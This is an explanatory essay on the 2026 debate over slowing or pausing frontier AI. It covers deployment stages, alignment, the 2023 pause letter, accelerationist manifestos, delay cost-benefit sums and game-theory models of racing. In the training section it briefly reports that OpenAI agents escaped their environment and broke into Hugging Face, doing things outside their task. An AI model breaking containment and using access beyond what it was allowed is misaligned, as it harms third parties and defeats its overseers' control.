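# Accelerate or pause: the dispute over deploying transformative AI, and how conflict can force a hasty release

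## What the dispute over deployment is about

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of the companies building the most capable AI publicly called for slower development, while their companies kept releasing stronger models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed its direction, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 19 November *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed new models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and two from Google. Amodei and Altman asked for limits again on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that the eleven weeks since the first essay had brought no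 new laws and no real enforcement.

The dispute is over when to deploy transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people want to deploy it as soon as anyone can build it, while others want to wait until its developers understand what it can do and what could go wrong.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas the related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A very able system might still change daily life slowly, because drug trials and elections take time. A system with uneven abilities might change a great deal at once if it was better than people at breaking into computers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made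 a similar point in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he wrote that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous if it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it doesn't surpass them all. A system's effects therefore depend a good deal on where people deploy it and on what terms.

### Four steps called deployment

People on both sides use "deploying" a model to mean training it, using it inside the company that built it, selling access to it, or publishing it for anyone to copy. Each step affects different people in different ways, and a rule about one may not cover the others.

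Training, the long computation in which a model learns from data and from practice at tasks, poses little risk to the public as long as the model stays where its developer put it. But somebody may steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei gave the security of the weights as one reason for moving the start of Anthropic's next big training run from November to January. A model that can act on computers may also escape by itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So far, developers have decided for themselves whether to train or stop. OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest model in September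 to do safety work, and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports the company's statement that it lost ground to competitors as a result.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it. The company's staff and systems are directly exposed to the model, and so is the next model if the current one helps to write it. Outsiders may be affected without ever using the model. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Company managers make the decision to deploy internally, often without announcing it, and of the four steps it is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Anthropic has now committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model (one at or near the highest current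 capability) to improve later ones. The legislation Amodei sketched on the same day would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

Release as a service comes next. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Release exposes the public to the model's errors and to customers' misuse of it, and shows rivals how far ahead or behind they are. The developer keeps the weights, so it can watch how people use the model, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. It also decides when to launch. Amodei wants the US government to have authority to block both training runs and releases, because he thinks only law can ensure that every company complies.

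A developer can go further and publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private machines and retrain it. Safety advocates worry about this because a user can customise a downloaded model until few of its guardrails remain, as VandeHei and Allen note. Each person with a copy decides whether and how to use it, and the developer cannot shut those copies down.

A pause on releasing models is much more limited than a pause on training them. In late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their strongest internal models. If the companies held those models back, the public would be safer from misuse, but the companies could still use the models internally, perhaps to develop their successors, and outsiders might know less than before about which models exist.

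### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Much of the argument depends on two technical ideas. One is alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Pachocki divides alignment into two kinds. A model has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the task in front of it, and value alignment if it keeps to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike any in its training. Training can cover only some situations, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned to the rest. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but still did other things that were plainly outside their task. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence,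 AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to have one.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. In its full form, an AI system would design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in 2026, says that this had not happened and was not inevitable. The partial form was well under way. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI, though the company thinks this figure is somewhat too high. People still chose most of the problems, and human review of the new code had become a bottleneck.

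How much this speeds up the whole enterprise is less certain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own help was much of the reason. Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one reading. Sceptics also see a wide gap, described in *RSI Is the New AGI*, between agents that write code under an engineer's direction and a system that runs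 its own research.

If a model has a small flaw in its values and helps to build the next model, the flaw may pass on and grow while people understand it less and less. Anthropic describes this as one possibility, and says it is also possible that capable, well-aligned models might find solutions to alignment that people had missed. Much of the disagreement about speed is about which outcome is more likely.

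### Speed, authority and reversibility

People often mix the question of how fast to deploy transformative AI with the questions of who may decide and whether anyone can undo a mistake. An answer to one settles less about the others than it might seem.

David Sacks, the co-chair of the president's science and technology council, disagrees with Amodei about both how fast AI should advance and who should set the pace. Sacks holds that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, but also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators and small ones cannot. The second objection would stand even if a slower pace were wise. In September, Sacks had in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei would answer that a company acting alone cannot bind the others.

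Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Developers could still move quickly until they reached such a limit. The proposal makes most sense to someone who fears that a step past a certain point can't be undone, since a developer that could return to the previous model would have less need to prove its safeguards beforehand.

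### The range of positions

Accelerationists, at one end of the dispute, think people should build and deploy AI as fast as possible, with few restraints. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and a founder of the effective accelerationism movement, is the best known. The movement's adherents generally consider the danger of extinction from AI negligible and trust free-market competition to handle whatever danger there is.

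A second group would accelerate selectively, putting defensive technology first, such as secure software, protection against pandemics, and tools that help people resist attack more than they help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for this since 2023. Some people who are otherwise cautious also find the idea compelling. Pachocki calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but does not treat it as a justification for racing.

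Amodei supports pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large.

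Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023 to demand the pause that Amodei rejects. It seeks an international halt to training the most powerful general systems, with training to resume only where developers can guarantee safety. This differs from pacing mainly in that work would stop until someone has shown that it is safe to continue, instead of going on during the checks. Senator Bernie Sanders goes furthest of the five, pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

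The positions overlap more than their names suggest. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, yet a developer that fails to prove its safeguards at one of their thresholds would have to stop there, which is effectively a pause. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and that it expected to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its chief executive, Amodei, later dismissed pausing, which seems to conflict with that statement unless he meant a long halt or one without verification. Which kind he meant is unclear from the word "pause" alone.

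### What "nobody wanted it" means

Several of the cases in this dispute involve a release that most participants later said they regretted or would have put off. Even so, it can be misleading to say that nobody wanted the release. Suppose a developer would most like everyone to wait, would accept everyone releasing, and would least like to wait while a rival releases. If it expects the rival to release, it releases too. It can truthfully say afterwards that it would rather everyone had waited, but it did want the release in the sense that it preferred releasing to its only other option, which was to wait while the rival went ahead.

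Governments can reason the same way. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was objecting to the US pausing alone, and didn't say whether Washington would favor a pause if everybody joined it.

Another developer might most prefer to continue while everyone else waits, since, as Anthropic observes, whoever continues through a pause could take the lead. Proof that the others had stopped would persuade the first developer to stop too, but it would make the second more eager to continue, and only a penalty would stop it. Both might make the same public case for slowing down, so their statements may not show which kind of developer each one is.

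Their conduct is better evidence, and in 2026 it was mixed. Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI suspended one and gave up plans to sell shares to the public that year, with Altman citing the amount of safety work to be done. But Axios reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The delays were a sacrifice, but a six-week delay is weak evidence of what a company would do if waiting meant losing its lead. Nor was it true that "nobody" wanted to press on, even in the month when rivals were most vocal in their agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, one of the largest developers, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

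## The 2023 pause letter and the accelerationist manifestos

The pause position and accelerationism both took their present form between May 2022 and October 2023, in a few short documents for a general audience. People still argue from these texts, although the models their authors had in mind are long out of date.

### The demand for six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly.

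The pause letter's demand was narrower than many people remember, since it applied to training and not to existing products. A company could have complied in full while still selling GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that only a very small number of developers could do the kind of training the institute wanted to stop.

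The institute argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also argued that choices such as whether to automate fulfilling jobs or create minds that might replace people "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It concluded that developers should build powerful systems only when they had good grounds for confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger grounds required for systems with larger possible effects.

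During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them, so that any system following the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Hardly anything meets that standard if one reads it literally. In a footnote, the institute claims ample legal precedent for it, but its example, the OECD's AI principles, requires only that systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. Cars and medicines meet the OECD's standard even though they kill some people every year.

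By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The total is unreliable because the letter leaked before its launch and pranksters added names, though the institute says it checked the prominent ones. Prominent signatories included Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, several researchers at DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers whom the institute had consulted on the draft. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite pause.

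The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. The leading developer may therefore have done roughly what the letter asked for a while, though for its own reasons and with nobody checking. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other. The letter could not relieve that pressure because it gave no lab any assurance about what the others would do.

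Governments did more than the labs. In July the White House obtained voluntary promises on testing and security from seven companies, and Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety for November. The institute had written in March that its wider reforms, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm, would take longer than six months, and that the proposed pause could help build political will for them. The institute had some success in building that will. A year after the letter, though, it observed that companies had put vast sums into infrastructure for training even larger models.

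### Effective accelerationism

Four pseudonymous writers published the first known text of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, as a newsletter in May 2022. Two of them, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), set out the movement's reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon.

Jezos and bayeslord start from a proposal by the physicist Jeremy England that matter with a steady external supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns more of it into entropy. In their view, living things are good at this and intelligent ones are better. They see companies and states as larger organisms of the same sort, and they call capitalism a form of intelligence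 because it steers resources to whichever of these are most useful to civilisation. They want to speed up the whole process, and describe doing so as following the "will of the universe".

Even if the physics is right, it doesn't establish what people should do, since a likely future may still be a bad one. A reader commenting under the notes illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back. It also isn't clear that the physics supports haste, since a cautious civilisation that lasted a billion years would presumably dissipate more energy than a hasty one that destroyed itself in a century.

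The movement's argument against central control is better than its thermodynamic one and doesn't depend on it. According to this argument, regulators work from simple models of a system too complicated to model. Information reaches them late and distorted, and if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, the damage spreads everywhere. Regulation also tends to make everyone do the same thing. On this point the notes borrow from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies among its members. Jezos and bayeslord reason that if rules reduce the variety of companies and products, society will adapt more slowly.

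Fisher's theorem concerns populations in which most individuals can fail without ending the population, as with competing apps. But a failure that harms everyone at once leaves nothing for selection to work on, and more variety makes it more likely that somebody will try something that causes such a failure.

The notes also take a position that many enthusiasts for fast progress would reject. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and Jezos expects intelligence to have to leave biology behind to reach the stars. Someone who holds this view might not consider humanity's replacement by AI a catastrophe. The notes add that nobody needs to worry about unconscious successors because conscious ones would outcompete them, but offer little support for this claim.

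### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He put Jezos and bayeslord first on his list of "patron saints" but did not share their indifference to biology. He wants people to remain the masters of technology and would like the human population to reach 50 billion or more.

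Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, since population and natural resources can't grow for ever. He says markets direct technology better than central planners do because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek held, the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and never reaches the planners. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, the loss from a delay falls mostly on the people who would have used it, and very little of it on AI companies.

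Andreessen sees AI as a universal problem solver and says medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could do together. He concludes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He also names the Precautionary Principle as an enemy and blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power. The principle is roughly that people should hold a technology back until its makers have shown it to be safe.

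Fortune (2023) asked in response whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. The Future of Life Institute had exempted systems smaller than GPT-4, which included most medical AI of the time. Andreessen could fairly reply that a universal problem solver has to be a general system, which is what the institute wanted to pause. He has no comparable answer about the lives AI might end. If holding back a technology that would have saved people is murder, releasing one that kills people is hardly better, so someone has to compare the deaths from delay with the deaths from release.

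### The arguments step by step

The accelerationist case, put together from these writings, runs as follows.

1. AI will prevent death and poverty on a large scale, so delay costs lives.
2. People discover and correct a technology's faults by using it, and markets do this better than planners.
3. An authority strong enough to hold AI back would be more dangerous than AI in many hands.
4. Rivals will keep building even if one company or country stops.
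5. Therefore people should build and deploy AI as fast as they can.

The case for a pause has a different starting point.

1. Developers don't know what a new model can do, or how it will behave, before they train it, and often not before they deploy it.
2. Whoever puts everyone else at risk has to show that the risk is acceptable. Other people don't have to show that it isn't.
3. With capable enough AI, some errors would leave nobody able to correct them.
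4. Therefore developers should stop before such errors become possible, and go on only once they have shown that it is safe.

The sharpest conflict is over whether people can correct mistakes once they have made them. Andreessen cites nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country built only a fraction of them, and people went on breathing coal smoke. The institute cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them, and biotechnology flourished afterwards. The rest of the world can still learn from even a very bad reactor accident, so decades of caution probably did more harm than good. The biologists feared an organism that could spread on its own, and they lost little by halting briefly. But most of them were academics with no product to sell, which made it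 far easier to stop.

Each argument also has a weaker step. The fourth accelerationist premise, like Bessent's remark about China, is an objection only to stopping alone. As for the pause argument, if developers can learn what a model can do only by training it, they won't learn much about the next model while training is halted. Taken alone, the argument's first premise better supports training a model and then studying it for a long time before release.

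### What a year's delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose that transformative AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, and that the only danger is that it might kill everyone. Waiting a year then costs 60 million lives. If the wait lowers the probability of extinction by an amount Δ, it saves 8 billion × Δ lives on average. The gain equals the loss when

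Δ = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075,

which is 0.75 percentage points. A year's wait pays if it cuts the risk by more than that. The six months that the institute asked for would have had to cut it by about 0.38 points.

The required reduction in risk is smaller when the risk is high, because people who die during the wait would have gained from an early launch only if it had gone well. If *p* is the chance that launching now would kill everyone, the required reduction is about 0.75 × (1 − *p*) points, which is 0.6 points if the risk is 20% and 0.38 if it is 50%.

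Delaying AI by a year would still lose about 60 million lives if AI took 20 years to conquer death, as it might, because trials and hospitals take time. Starting a year late would mean finishing a year late, with the losses spread over two decades. The total shrinks only if AI would never prevent some of these deaths, or if ordinary medicine would have prevented some of them anyway. If AI could eventually prevent only a tenth of deaths, for example, the bar would fall to 0.075 points.

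How long the people saved by AI go on to live matters more. Counting every life equally is reasonable if AI would give everyone centuries more. But if it only cured today's diseases, someone saved from dying this year would typically be old and might gain ten years, whereas extinction would take perhaps 45 years from the average person alive. Counting years of life instead of lives would then lower the bar to about 0.17 points.

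The argument that a pause would lead to deaths also assumes that it would delay the AI that saves lives. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that the frontier labs other than Google put few people on healthcare because their revenue comes from coding, and that some have one person or nobody working on it (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). However, staff numbers are a poor guide to what a pause would delay if general models can do medical research for outside scientists who buy access to them.

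Other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics, raise the bar for delaying AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most of these threats, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. If they add up to a 0.25% chance of extinction each year and AI would remove it, the bar rises from 0.75 points to 1. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the others, and to increase it when the risk from AI is low.

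A person can think AI is very dangerous and still have no reason to wait, if waiting doesn't make it safer. If the chance of extinction is 20% and a year of safety work removes a fiftieth of it, the risk falls by 0.4 points. That is less than the 0.6 points needed to justify a year's delay, so it's better to launch now. If a year's work halves the danger, it's worth waiting four years, until the risk is down to 1.25% and another year would no longer be worthwhile. People who agree exactly about the danger can therefore disagree about delay, because they disagree about how quickly safety research reduces it.

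The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, in this case ordinary mortality. In the simplest model, people now have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance of doom, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *p* is below about 97%.

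That figure is easy to misuse because it compares launching with never launching, and almost nobody in the dispute wants to wait forever. It also gives a thousandth extra year the same value as the first, which Bostrom's later models do not. Those models include progress in safety, and their results are usually more moderate. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This plan makes sense if researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. It fits poorly with both e/acc, which has no pause, and the 2023 letter, which put the pause before training.

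### Whose lives count

These sums count only people alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has set aside the alternative of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future, and that anyone judging the best timing overall would have to consider it.

Bostrom had weighed delay against safety in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* and came out firmly for safety. Every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses only a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by about one ten-millionth of a percentage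 point, which almost any useful safety work would do. The main drawback of waiting would then be McAleese's, the chance that something else destroys humanity first.

So the same philosopher's methods support haste or great patience, depending on whether future people count. Most people probably don't fully hold either view. They care about their grandchildren, including those not yet born, but much less about people who might one day live in other galaxies.

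Interests also differ by age among people alive today. In a rich country, a 20-year-old has roughly a one in a thousand chance of dying within the year, and an 85-year-old nearly one in ten. A purely selfish 20-year-old should therefore accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, while the 85-year-old would need a cut about a hundred times as large. Bostrom finds that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, favours launching sooner still, presumably because the people closest to death have the most to lose from delay.

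The surgery comparison hides this conflict because a patient decides about their own operation, whereas a few companies would be operating on everybody at once, including the young and healthy and people who had refused. An average over 8 billion people can show that the gamble is good for the group, but not that anyone is entitled to take it on the others' behalf. The calculation therefore doesn't answer the institute's point about unelected tech leaders.

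### Later demands for a halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a signatory of the 2023 letter, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that because developers grow AI systems through training and don't design their goals, the systems will end up with goals other than the intended ones. A superintelligence with such goals, they argue, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them, and humanity would get no second attempt. If they are right, waiting passes every test in the previous sections except the one about how fast safety research works, and they are pessimistic about that too. They want an international treaty to stop development for as long as necessary.

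In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter statement. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, it called for a ban on developing AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio and Apple co-founder Wozniak, who had both signed the 2023 letter, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

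The statement fixes some of the letter's faults by replacing an arbitrary six months with conditions for resuming and by leaving ordinary AI products alone. But nobody can be sure before training whether a model will outperform all humans, whereas a lab can check how much computing power it is about to use. "Broad scientific consensus" may also be a condition that no evidence could meet in a field whose leading researchers disagree this much. A supporter might answer that nobody should be building a system if experts still disagree about whether it will kill people.

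In November 2026, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Hendrycks returned to limits on training, proposing an indefinite pause on the largest runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Constantin reports that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but decided that "a more blunt intervention" was needed after the companies had blocked them for years.

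### Three objections to a pause

During a pause on training, manufacturers would keep making better chips, and companies might keep installing them. Once the pause ended, developers could leap suddenly to more capable models, with no chance to learn from the ones in between. McAleese lists this hardware overhang among the things that could make AI more dangerous after a delay. A longer pause would create a larger overhang. If available computing power quadruples each year, it doubles in six months, a modest jump, and grows about a thousandfold in five years.

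The usual reply is to raise the limit in small steps when the pause ends, so that nobody can use all the new hardware at once. This would work only if the authority that imposed the pause was still strong enough to manage its end. Hendrycks's version makes the problem somewhat worse, because labs could continue selling access to their existing models and would have a strong incentive to keep buying chips.

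People also ask what researchers would do during a pause. In 2023 the institute proposed developing shared protocols and making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. Hendrycks similarly proposes making models more reliable and secure, closing the loopholes that let users get round their safeguards, and helping to patch critical infrastructure. These tasks are useful and clearly possible with today's models, but it is unclear whether they would teach anyone how to align a superintelligence.

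The years since the letter don't clearly support either side. After more than three years of research, Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Evan Hubinger. Accelerationists can argue that this shows time alone doesn't solve the problem. Their opponents can argue that each new model arrived before researchers had understood the last, and that a pause, which nobody has tried, would change that.

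The third objection is about enforcement. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Hendrycks on the DealBook panel that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is the most concrete version of the accelerationists' third premise, and it is true of only some bans.

At present, a frontier training run needs a huge number of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could monitor these buildings without monitoring ordinary people, much as they monitor plants that enrich uranium. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the limit on computing power would have to keep falling during a long pause, and more people would come under it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best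 chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a limit low enough to cover equipment in a private garage.

Vitalik Buterin has looked for a way to pause with less surveillance. In January 2025 he added an emergency measure to his defence-first programme, which he calls defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Governments could then cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment. Each approval would apply to all the chips or none, so governments couldn't quietly exempt favoured users. The scheme replaces surveillance of users with control over the few factories that can make such chips. It wouldn't affect chips that people already own, and it would give three institutions the kind of power that Jezos and bayeslord warned about, although they could use it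 only to shut chips down.

### The accelerationist case since 2025

In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, warned that the country could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). The Future of Life Institute had answered this worry in 2023 by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they can't control. The first reply can't justify an indefinite pause, while the second can, but only to people who already think the system would be uncontrollable.

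Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, made a more philosophical argument in 2025. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that inventions follow from earlier discoveries more or less regardless of what anyone wants, which is why separate inventors so often invent the same thing at the same time. Because societies that refuse a powerful technology fall behind those that adopt it, they conclude that full automation is coming and that people can only choose whether to hurry it along. The early e/acc writers held a similar view, and Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes their claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

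The institute's list of technologies that society did hold back, such as human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos, is only a partial answer, because none of them offered anything like the wealth or military power that AI does. Nuclear power is a better answer, because it offered cheap energy to every industrial country and yet, by Andreessen's own account, fear and regulation held it back for half a century. If he is right, a society can slow down even a very valuable technology for decades. And if AI is certain to arrive eventually, a delay of a few years may still determine how safe it is when it does.

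## How rivals can reach a release that none of them wants

People who say that nobody can hold AI back usually have competition in mind. Each developer might slow down if the others did, but none can count on the others to do so. Philosophers and economists have examined this idea with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of their models, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that can be bad for every player even though none would gain by changing only its own choice.

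In the models, a hasty release can happen in several ways. Developers may skimp on safety to win, the most optimistic of them may act alone, they may distrust one another, or they may deploy because they fear someone else will do so first. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

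Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability matters more when its maximum, µ, is larger. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which matters little if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a lot if they range from 0 to 1.

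If two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and at first neither knows how capable either of them is, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

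Now suppose each team learns its own capability. A weak team knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In equilibrium, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team always wins, but sometimes both teams are weak, so even the winner has low safety. The overall probability of disaster is 0.33.

If the teams also know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the other team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of success instead of none. To prevent that, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3. The other team could then win only by abandoning safety, and its AI would be certain to fail. So the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster because its rival is close behind and both of them know it. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability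 of disaster is 0.42.

Knowing more about a rival's progress therefore makes this race more dangerous. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers knew almost nothing, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that publish test scores with each new model know far more about one another's progress.

Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With the same enmity and the same µ, five teams competing in complete ignorance face a risk of 0.6, compared with zero for two teams. Halving enmity in the two-team race lowers the risk from 0.33 to 0.19 when teams know only their own capability, and from 0.42 to 0.23 when they know both teams' capabilities. The paper suggests mergers, joint projects, and research into technical approaches in which cutting corners gains a team little. It also considers keeping progress secret, but notes that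 secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The high figures assume that teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. If teams instead value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10, their enmity on the model's scale is only 1/11. The risk then falls to 0.10 if teams know only their own capability and to 0.04 if they also know their rival's, so in this case knowing about the rival makes the race safer. The predicted risk, and whether openness increases it, depend mainly on how developers compare losing with a disaster.

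### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can release too early without competing at all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. It assumes that the members all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is. Whoever is most optimistic about the step decides whether it happens, so it happens too often, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

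Suppose five developers could each release a similar model, and releasing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. None of them knows this value, so each estimates it with a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. A developer wrongly approves when its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so the probability that at least one releases the model is 0.58. If a release needed a majority, at least three developers would have to make the same mistake, and the probability would be only 0.03.

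With ten developers, the chance that at least one releases the model rises to 0.82. Each is as careful as before and the average estimate is still right, but there are more chances for one of them to make a large error. The developer that releases the model wants to release it, though most of the others usually don't.

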